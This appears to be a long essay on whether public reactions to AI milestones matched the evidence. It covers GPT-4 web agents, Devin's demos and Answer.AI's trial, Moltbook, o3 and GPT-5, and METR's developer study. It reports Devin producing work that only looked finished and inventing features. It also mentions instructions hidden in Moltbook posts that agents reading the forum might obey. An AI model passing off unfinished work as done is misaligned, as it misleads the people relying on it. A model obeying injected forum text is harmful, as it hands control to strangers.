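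GPT-4 seemed capable in conversation but made a poor agent, partly because small error rates add up over a long task. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step will finish only 36% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it would finish 82% of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes can do better than this, but GPT-4 was bad at noticing them. Kwa and colleagues later examined 31 failed attempts by agents using the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of them, the agent kept repeating actions that did not work. This happened in only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a model from late 2024, even though o1's failures came on harder tasks.

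### GPT-4 on ordinary websites

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., July 2023) introduced one of the first realistic tests of agents on the web. The researchers built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing a shop's content. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo or posting a question to a forum. When a task required changing something on a website, a program checked whether the change had happened, so an agent could make the change by any route.

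Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of the tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the full set. Its score fell to 12% when it was told to stop if a task was impossible, because it then gave up on more than half of the tasks that were possible. Small changes in wording could also make it fail. It completed every task in only four of 61 groups of closely related tasks.

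A user who had seen GPT-4 pass an Amazon interview, or who knew its time horizon, would hardly have expected this. METR estimates that the original GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes on software tasks and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. With those figures, the time horizon formula predicts a success rate of more than 60% on tasks that take people 110 seconds. But those horizons are for software, and operating websites was one of GPT-4's weaker areas.

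But the 14% also reflected the simple software around GPT-4. *WebOperator* (2025) lists a later agent, AWM, that completed 35.5% of WebArena with GPT-4, and another that completed 45.7% with GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version. Later developers could study the published tasks, which probably helped. Even so, the first benchmark result seems to have been far below what GPT-4 could do, though AutoGPT enthusiasts overrated the model.

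### How the judgements look now

Bubeck was right that GPT-4 was unusually broad and a large advance on earlier models. In the original version of METR's data, the 50% horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, to about 5 minutes for GPT-4 a year later. That is an eightfold increase, compared with the little over threefold expected from the long-run trend. But the claim that GPT-4 was "superhuman at coding" was wrong, except perhaps for short, self-contained puzzles, because it failed half of the software tasks that a skilled person finishes in four minutes.

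Bubeck also said that things were "accelerating dramatically", though he was unsure whether this would last. Others were revising their expectations too. An open letter that March called for a pause in training more powerful models, and researchers surveyed in 2023 expected human-level AI sooner than those surveyed in 2022. Anyone who expected agents to keep improving at the previous year's pace would have been disappointed by the next year. METR's time horizon estimates for the leading models stayed between 3 and 6 minutes until May 2024, though o1 reached 38 minutes by that December. Estimates for single models are rough, but GPT-4 seems to have been a poor guide to progress over the following year, though a better one over the following three.

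The enthusiasts for AutoGPT were wrong about what agents could do in 2023. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" had already described GPT-4's lack of memory, weak planning and tendency to persist in a mistake, and users met much the same faults in AutoGPT. But the basic design was sound. Today's agents still run on much the same loop, which better models and better surrounding software have made useful.

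Later progress has also supported Bubeck's view more than many of his critics might have expected. In the 2023 interview he thought it plausible that AI would prove new theorems, and imagined a future model proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026. This suggests he was right to take GPT-4's abilities seriously as a sign of what might follow, though the claim that GPT-4 was an early form of AGI is too vague for any result to settle.

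Web agents have also improved greatly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists two that complete more than 71% of WebArena, one using GPT-5 and the other Gemini 3 Pro, but recommends a corrected version of the benchmark because some of the original instructions and scoring checks were faulty. *cotomi Act* (2026) describes an agent that completed 80.4% of the 179 tasks used to compare it with students, who completed 78.2%. The difference is about four tasks, so it is fairer to call the results roughly equal.

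Agents still have room to improve on harder tests. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduced 300 new tasks across 20 applications, including tasks that require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. The best agents, using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the tasks. The change since 2023 is even larger on software tasks, where the 50% time horizon has grown from 4 minutes to about a working week.

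## Demonstrations people watched: Devin in 2024 and Moltbook in 2026

Anyone could download AutoGPT and watch it get stuck. But when the startup Cognition announced its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024, most people could only watch videos of it. Most people saw Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, through screenshots that others had chosen. Many drew large conclusions about AI from these videos and screenshots.

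### How a weak agent can give a good demonstration

The presenter of a demonstration chooses the task and the best attempt, can cut the hours when nothing worked, and may have reworded the task or fixed something along the way. On social media, users select what others see by sharing what startles them and ignoring the rest.

A presenter can make an agent look more capable than it is by choosing which results to show, even without altering the agent's work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 15% of tasks, and the presenter tries 20. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.85^20, or about 4%, so the presenter has about a 96% chance of getting at least one success to show.

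| Agent's success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 15% | 96% |
| 60% | almost 100% |

A viewer learns almost nothing from a video of the best of 20 attempts about whether the agent's success rate is 15% or 60%, because an agent with either rate would nearly always succeed at least once. If the presenter had fixed a single task in advance, the better agent would have been four times as likely to succeed. The video is still evidence against a success rate as low as 1%.

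### What Cognition showed

In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, presented seven examples of Devin's work. In one it built and published an interactive website, and in another it fixed a bug in a widely used algebra program. The most striking claim was that Devin could do "real jobs" on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Cognition did not say how many attempts it made to get the seven examples. At a success rate of 15%, seven successes would take about 47 attempts on average.

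Cognition announced a $21 million investment at the same time as Devin's launch, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* asked whether the launch was a marketing stunt. Only developers admitted from Cognition's waiting list could check by using Devin, and some of them posted enthusiastically about it on X.

Wu also published a benchmark score. SWE-bench consists of problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and an agent passes if its changes to the code satisfy a set of tests. Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen problems, or 13.86%. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model that had been told which files to edit. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) described two of Devin's failures alongside two successes, and said the comparison was not strict because Devin could explore the whole project and run its code, while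 the earlier models could not. Some of the sevenfold gain therefore came from better tools, so the jump was an unreliable guide to how fast the underlying models were improving.

The score was an informative measure of Devin's capability level, though. It meant that Devin failed on about six in seven problems of this kind, and viewers could have read the score in the same announcement as the videos.

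### The Upwork video

In April 2024, Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video in detail. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises what he and others found. The client wanted detailed instructions for running some existing AI models on an Amazon cloud server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which didn't mention instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote code and a report instead of instructions. It also appeared to find and fix a bug that a human had missed, but the bug was in a file Devin had created. Devin took many hours, whereas Brown did what the client had asked for in about half an hour.

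Another critic, Devansh, noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that Cognition had looked for a job that would suit Devin. As 80 Level points out, companies often pick favourable examples for promotional videos. The altered task is a more serious problem because it misled viewers about which job Devin was doing. Knowing how many attempts Cognition had made would not have corrected that mistake.

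In *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann quotes Brown calling Devin's work "kind of impressive". But Brown objected to the company's claim that viewers would see Devin get paid for it.

### What people found when they could use Devin

Cognition released Devin more widely in December 2024, for $500 a month. A team at Answer.AI, a small research lab, used it for a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025).

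The first two tasks went well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, which took an hour but needed only a few minutes of a person's attention. It then built a tool to track the positions of planets, following instructions a team member sent from his phone. The team began to imagine Devin writing documentation while they sat in meetings. But of the 20 tasks they eventually tried, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. The third success was a set of research notes containing code that did not quite work, so a stricter grader might have counted only two successes.

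Devin failed in several ways:

- It got stuck. When it had to collect a researcher's latest 25 papers from Google Scholar, it became lost in the code of the web pages and never got out.
- It wrote far more code than the job needed, and the team found some of it harder to understand than starting again.
- It carried on with impossible work. It spent over a day trying to make a hosting service do something the service does not support, and invented features along the way.
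- It produced things that only looked finished. A colour theme seemed to work until someone tried to change it and found that all the colours came from the default settings.

Some failed attempts took longer than doing the job by hand. One team member spent several hours trying to fix a feature, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

The 15% success rate is close to Devin's benchmark score, but the match is partly luck. Even in a random sample of 20 tasks, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. These tasks were not a random sample, and several involved Answer.AI's own programming tools, which Devin handled badly and most companies do not use.

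The team said they could find no pattern in which tasks would work. None of the nine tasks that involved existing code succeeded, which may be a pattern but could easily be chance. If three successes were placed at random among the 20 tasks, all three would fall outside those nine about one time in seven.

If the team had published after two tasks, their review would have been as enthusiastic as the posts on X. Using Devin corrected the impression given by the demonstrations because the team kept testing for a month and counted the results.

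A developer at Liquid AI got similar results in December. In *Testing Devin* (2024), one of ten tasks succeeded fully and another partly, at a cost of $212. Four months later the developer thought Devin was worth three to five interns to each engineer, and was paying for it personally, but still complained in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that AI fails as soon as a task becomes slightly more complex. The developer's opinion of Devin may have risen because it improved or because the developer had learned which tasks to give it.

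### Coding agents since then

Larger records also suggest improvement, though they have a similar problem. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the weekly acceptance rate for Devin's pull requests rose from about 60% to about 80%. The rise is smaller if every pull request counts equally, since Devin's overall rate for the last 11 weeks was 68%. But by then Devin was also doing more work on new features, which maintainers reject more often than documentation. Devin was weakest at fixing bugs, where maintainers accepted 46% of its changes, compared with 83% for OpenAI's Codex.

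*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found rising acceptance rates for several agents, including Devin, and suggests that teams had become better at writing instructions and checking the results. The rate can change quickly for other reasons too. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks the agent's public work, puts Devin's acceptance rate at 70% for the eight weeks to mid-October 2026, up from 60% in the previous eight. About 87% of the accepted changes in the later period had no recorded review on GitHub, so people may have accepted many of them without looking closely.

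Benchmarks show a much bigger change. By February 2026, the best models solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had checked for fairness. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them, such as tests that rejected correct answers. It also found that leading models could recite some of the original solutions, which they had evidently seen in training. The faults lower scores and memorisation raises them, so the rise from 14% to 81% is not an exact measure of progress. Still, memorisation alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, especially as time horizons on other software tasks grew from minutes to days.

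Passing tests is also easier than writing code that a maintainer would want to keep. Cognition built a benchmark to test whether models can write such code, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported that the most capable models of June 2026 still struggled with it.

Devin is now a large business. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) reports that Cognition's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in September and that 14,000 engineers at Citigroup use Devin. The bank's chief executive says it has made development more efficient and helped cut spending on outside technology suppliers by 30%. Sales and an executive's account are weaker evidence than a controlled trial, but it is hard to imagine this much demand for an agent that still failed six times in seven.

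So the critics were right about Devin in 2024, but over the next two years such agents did come to do a great deal of programming, as other people had expected. The Upwork video was weak evidence for that expectation, and Answer.AI's 20 tasks would have been equally weak evidence that coding agents would stay bad.

### What people saw on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, during a winter when many programmers were forming opinions of coding agents by using them. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, previously known as Clawdbot and Moltbot. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes OpenClaw as open-source software for building agents that can use outside tools and services with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent typically checked the forum about every four hours and posted or commented if its instructions and the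 model led it to.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Agents debated whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans called "Crustafarianism". Some seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which technology starts to advance too fast for people to follow. Karpathy called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently", and was struck that the agents seemed to be organising themselves. "Takeoff" means something similar to the singularity, but "adjacent" makes his statement more cautious than Musk's.

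The crowd had 43,000 posts a day to choose from. If only one in 10,000 looked like the start of a machine uprising, that would supply about four new screenshots a day.

### Who was behind the posts

Within days, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register, and it had no way to detect people posting as agents themselves. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

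The ratio shows that the number of agents was a poor measure of interest in the site, but it does not show who wrote the posts. One person can run 88 agents without writing any of their posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes, so its posting must have been mostly automatic.

Humans could also influence posts less directly than by typing them. Each agent had files describing its beliefs, personality and posting habits, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that these made it more like a programmable character than an independent actor. If an owner sets up an agent as a prophet and it then writes sermons without further input, those sermons are weak evidence that agents tend to invent religions.

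Li tried to estimate how many agents were acting on their own from the gaps between their posts. He divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.30. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was following its schedule, and scores above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5 and 55% scored above 1, with the rest unclear.

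These percentages are rough. An agent that woke every four hours but posted at random half the time would score about 0.71 and count as unclear, even if no human intervened. Li also looked for signs of human direction in the posts' wording, such as advertising, but found no detectable connection between these signs and the timing. His best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, though the owners did not necessarily choose the words.

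Li then traced six of the phenomena that had made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged another, and the evidence on the last was mixed. He also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several popular screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. Li's claim that people "overwhelmingly" drove these phenomena is stronger than the timing data can support, but the screenshots were clearly bad evidence of what agents do on their own.

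### What the agents did together

Moltbook did show that tens of thousands of agents could read one another's posts and write relevant replies on a public site, whereas a well-known Stanford experiment in 2023 had used 25 agents. Moltbook also exposed the danger that an agent reading a forum may obey instructions hidden there. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory found such instructions in 2.6% of the content.

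The agents showed much less sign of organising themselves. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated 23 times less often than people do on human social networks. About a third of messages were copies of popular templates. A religion or a conspiracy would need more sustained contact than this. However, agents that wake every few hours and mostly read the newest posts would struggle to hold a long conversation, so the site's design may have hidden some ability to cooperate.

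Musk's remark was about the capability trend, and Moltbook provided almost no evidence on that. Language models could already write in the voice of a robot wondering whether it was conscious. The website was new, and OpenClaw had made agents easier to run, but earlier models were already capable of posting on a forum. The agents also had no shared task at which they could succeed or fail.

Companies now sell teams of agents that work toward a shared goal. Devin Bots, which Cognition launched in November 2026, divide a software project among several Devin agents and manage the work for days or weeks. A customer who asks for an Android version of an iPhone app can try the new app to see whether the agents cooperated successfully.

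## From o3 to GPT-5: high hopes and disappointment in 2025

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, some people who tried it concluded that AGI had arrived. Its successor, GPT-5, came out less than four months later, at about the time the existing trend implied. GPT-5 was more capable than o3, but many people who tried it concluded that progress had stalled.

### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

o3 first became known for a benchmark score. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, four months before the public could use it, and showed how an early version had done on ARC-AGI. Each ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but language models had been very bad at it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score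 on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's models had improved from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The early version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, or 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In the cheaper test it made 6 attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated cost of $26. In the more expensive test it made 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

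François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough" and thought everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. But he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He expected that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark.

The jump from 5% to 75.7% probably exaggerates how fast AI was improving in general. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. Other systems were also getting better at ARC-AGI. When combined, entries to a public competition that used little computing power could already score 81% on a separate private set of puzzles.

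### Cowen's "AGI day"

The economist Tyler Cowen declared o3 AGI on the day of its release. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he told readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that AGI might be like pornography, which people know when they see it. A follow-up post, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), said that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, although some simple questions could trick it.

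Asking a model many questions is a good test of how much it knows and how well it explains things, but a poor test of whether it can finish a long piece of work. Cowen also chose the questions himself and did not say how often o3 was wrong.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, was more cautious. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he described o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI" because they could perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some they had not been specifically trained for. They were superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, so people often needed expertise to tell which were which.

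In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus (2025) called Cowen's argument "half-assed". The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, which differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats this score as conclusive evidence against Cowen, but he had already granted that o3 failed some questions that people find simple. He and his critics disagreed less about what o3 could do than about whether such failures rule out AGI, which a test score can't settle.

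Cowen thought people would take a long time to learn to use AGI properly, and he expected neither a sudden transformation nor much reaction from financial markets.

### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, calling it at launch a "significant step along the path to AGI", according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*. Five days later, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a New Yorker article by Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport, introduced GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress on language models had stalled. Newport also told NPR that GPT-5 was "a great piece of technology" but not the transformative one people had been promised, according to Georgetown's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*.

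Some benchmark results supported the disappointed users. Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* that the model was about level with Google's and xAI's best models on PhD-level science questions and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on either version of ARC-AGI. On a benchmark of research skills, it led by less than the margin of error. Its gain in difficult mathematics was in line with the trend. These results show that OpenAI's rivals had nearly caught up, which could happen even if the whole field was moving quickly.

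Other complaints had little to do with capability. OpenAI had removed older models from ChatGPT, and *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes how some users had treated those models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Those users could feel the loss of the older models even if the replacement was more capable.

### Where the two models stood on the trend

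o3 was above the trend in METR's time horizons. *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* gives o3 a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out less than two months earlier. Kwa and colleagues give o3 a longer horizon of 110 minutes. According to METR, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Excluding seven faulty tasks would raise the 50% horizon by about 28%.

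Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. It considered both gains consistent with the long-term trend. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon should have grown about 19-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was slightly above the trend. That difference could easily be measurement error, since METR puts the historical uncertainty for a single model at about a factor of two in each direction. METR also advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A stall after GPT-4 would still have been visible, because GPT-5's horizon would have been only about five minutes.

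The capability index leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When o3 came out, the expected best score on the faster trend was 145.7. The model scored 147.1, about five weeks ahead of the trend, though the difference was within its margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150.0, against an expected 150.1. If the best score had kept rising at the older rate, it would have been only about 138 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

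Epoch AI set the scale to give GPT-5 a score of 150, as its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so the informative part is the distance between GPT-5 and the other models. Epoch AI fitted the line using models released up to June 2026, so nobody could have consulted it in August 2025. But METR's evidence was available then. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covered June to August of that year, said that AI's ability to work autonomously might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

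Even knowing all this, a person could reasonably be disappointed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, written that August, estimates that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. However, the improvement could have been a single jump at o3, followed by a return to the usual pace. The author had thought there was a good case for much faster progress, perhaps to horizons of 8 hours by then, and was one of several forecasters who now expected AGI later. GPT-5 was bad news for anyone who had expected the trend to steepen, but it did not show that progress had stopped, which was the popular conclusion.

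### Why steady progress felt like a stall

People compared GPT-5 with the models they had just been using. GPT-4 led the capability index for about a year after its release, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than the original GPT-4 but only 3 more than o3. Lewis would object to treating these points as equal units, but GPT-5 was clearly much further from GPT-4 than from o3. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users would have seen the whole improvement at once.

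They would also have noticed it more easily on some tasks than on others. The table applies the time horizon formula to 50% horizons of 5 minutes for GPT-4, 90 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. It assumes that each model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's two horizons imply.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-4 succeeds | o3 succeeds | GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
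| 1 minute | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 29% | 82% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 7% | 44% | 53% |

Someone who gave o3 and GPT-5 only one-minute tasks would see no difference. With two-hour tasks, they would need several hundred per model to detect the difference reliably, but usually only about ten to tell GPT-5 from GPT-4. So hands-on use can exaggerate progress, but it can also hide it, especially when people keep asking for things the old model already did well. These figures are for software tasks, but the same limit applies to everyday requests. If o3 could already write a good email to a landlord, GPT-5 had little room to do better.

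Benchmarks can also become too easy to show progress. By the time GPT-5 came out, models already scored close to 100% on most of the tests where GPT-3 had managed a meaningful score, so those tests could not be used to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers can replace such tests, but most users have no reason to think up harder tasks. GPT-5's clearest strength was coding, particularly turning an idea into a working website or app. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) points out that this was less likely to go viral than OpenAI's improved image generator had been.

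Many users were also not getting the model that topped the rankings. ChatGPT now used an automatic "router" to send each request to one of several versions of GPT-5, some much weaker than others, with a "thinking" mode for harder problems. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that part of this system failed for much of a day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

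Repairing the router did not fix the underlying problem. Mollick, again quoted by Willison (2025), explained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that this could change within a conversation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked GPT-5 first with high reasoning effort but below GPT-4.1, a model from April, with minimal effort. On Epoch AI's index, the smallest version, GPT-5 nano, scored 6 points less than o3. A user who had always chosen o3 could therefore be right that the answers had got worse, but would be wrong to conclude that the best available AI had stopped improving. Anyone who relied on the headline scores would have overestimated the quality of the answers many ChatGPT users were getting.

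People had expected a great deal from GPT-5. According to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), many thought the model would arrive in 2024. Instead, OpenAI released 4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, and saved the name GPT-5 for later. AI companies' leaders were also making increasingly bold claims. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that AI was starting to surpass humans at "almost all intellectual tasks". An ordinary improvement looks like a failure next to a claim like that. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blames such expectations for the story that AI progress had stalled.

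### The agents that did not join the workforce

The sceptics had better evidence from workplaces. At the start of 2025, Altman had written that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, talked about agents filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

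A year later, Newport argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. He accepted that coding agents had become impressive, but found no equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Marcus told him that companies were building "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", and that language models could never deliver what the companies had promised. Karpathy thought "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate description than the year of the agent.

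One bad session with a menu is no better evidence than one good demonstration, but METR's measurements are consistent with Newport's example. If GPT-5's 137-minute horizon was also 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, it would be roughly 1.5 to 3.5 minutes for that kind of work. METR also observed that agents usually did better on its software tasks than in messier real settings. They could solve coding problems that take a person an hour, yet make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

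Newport was right about most office work in 2025, and people who inferred from coding agents that other jobs would change within months were wrong. Altman's statement was more cautious than Benioff's, and coding agents arguably met part of it. But Newport also concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees, and Marcus's "never" went further. The failures of 2025 showed that agents were not capable enough at the time, but they were weak evidence about how soon that would change.

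Capability continued to rise after GPT-5. By June 2026 the best index score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, again very close to the line. In April 2025, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* calculated that horizons would reach 16 hours within a year if they kept doubling every three and a half months. METR reached the 16-hour limit of its task suite in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

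Programmers' opinions of agents had changed sharply over the preceding winter. The evidence for other office work is thinner and comes mainly from benchmarks such as WebArena. Agents have improved greatly on these benchmarks, but they may well do worse in a real office, where nobody has prepared the task for them.

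## The METR trials: how much faster developers felt and how fast they were

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster.

### How the first trial worked

The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. In the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and tried to split up any that would take more than two hours. They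 then forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. After the forecast, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that job.

If the toss allowed AI, developers could use whatever tools they liked, or none. If it didn't, they could not use generative AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. They recorded their screens, sent the finished code to the project for its usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported how long it had all taken. METR paid them $150 an hour.

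Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed pull requests. Those numbers can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write more verbose code or a developer may split one task into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers choose their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that using AI made tasks take 19% longer. METR gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

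Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers thought it had taken about 80.

### Why the developers felt faster

The 19% figure comes from times that the developers themselves reported, so they probably misjudged how long a job would have taken without AI more than how long it did take. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% on a job that took 119 minutes would have to think the job would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Developers don't do the same job both with and without AI, so their ordinary experience would not correct that belief.

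The developers were reasonably good at the easier problem of telling long jobs from short ones. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for jobs where they could use AI and 0.59 for jobs where they could not.

The optimism did not come from hands-on use. Becker and colleagues also gave a detailed description of the trial to 34 experts in economics, who predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 in machine learning, who predicted 38%. Both groups were further from the truth than the developers were. Working with AI for many hours made the developers' estimate only slightly more accurate, lowering it from 24% to 20%.

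The screen recordings suggest one reason slower work might feel faster. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking what the AI had written. Some said working this way took less effort, though Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether developers were trading speed for ease.

Ease is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. The engineers consistently felt more productive with AI, but their reports on concentration and mental effort got worse. People can apparently feel more productive with AI even when the work is becoming less pleasant.

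### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five of them:

- The developers expected too much from AI, and may have kept using it when it was not helping.
- They knew their projects extremely well, so there was less for AI to add. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with.
- The projects were large and complicated, and AI sometimes made strange changes in unrelated parts of the code.
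- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand.
- The AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a particular line had to stay for the sake of older software.

The evidence went against six other explanations, including outdated models and an unfamiliar editor, and was unclear on the remaining ten. For example, developers showed no obvious improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but they might have improved with much more practice. The trial was too small to test each explanation properly, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

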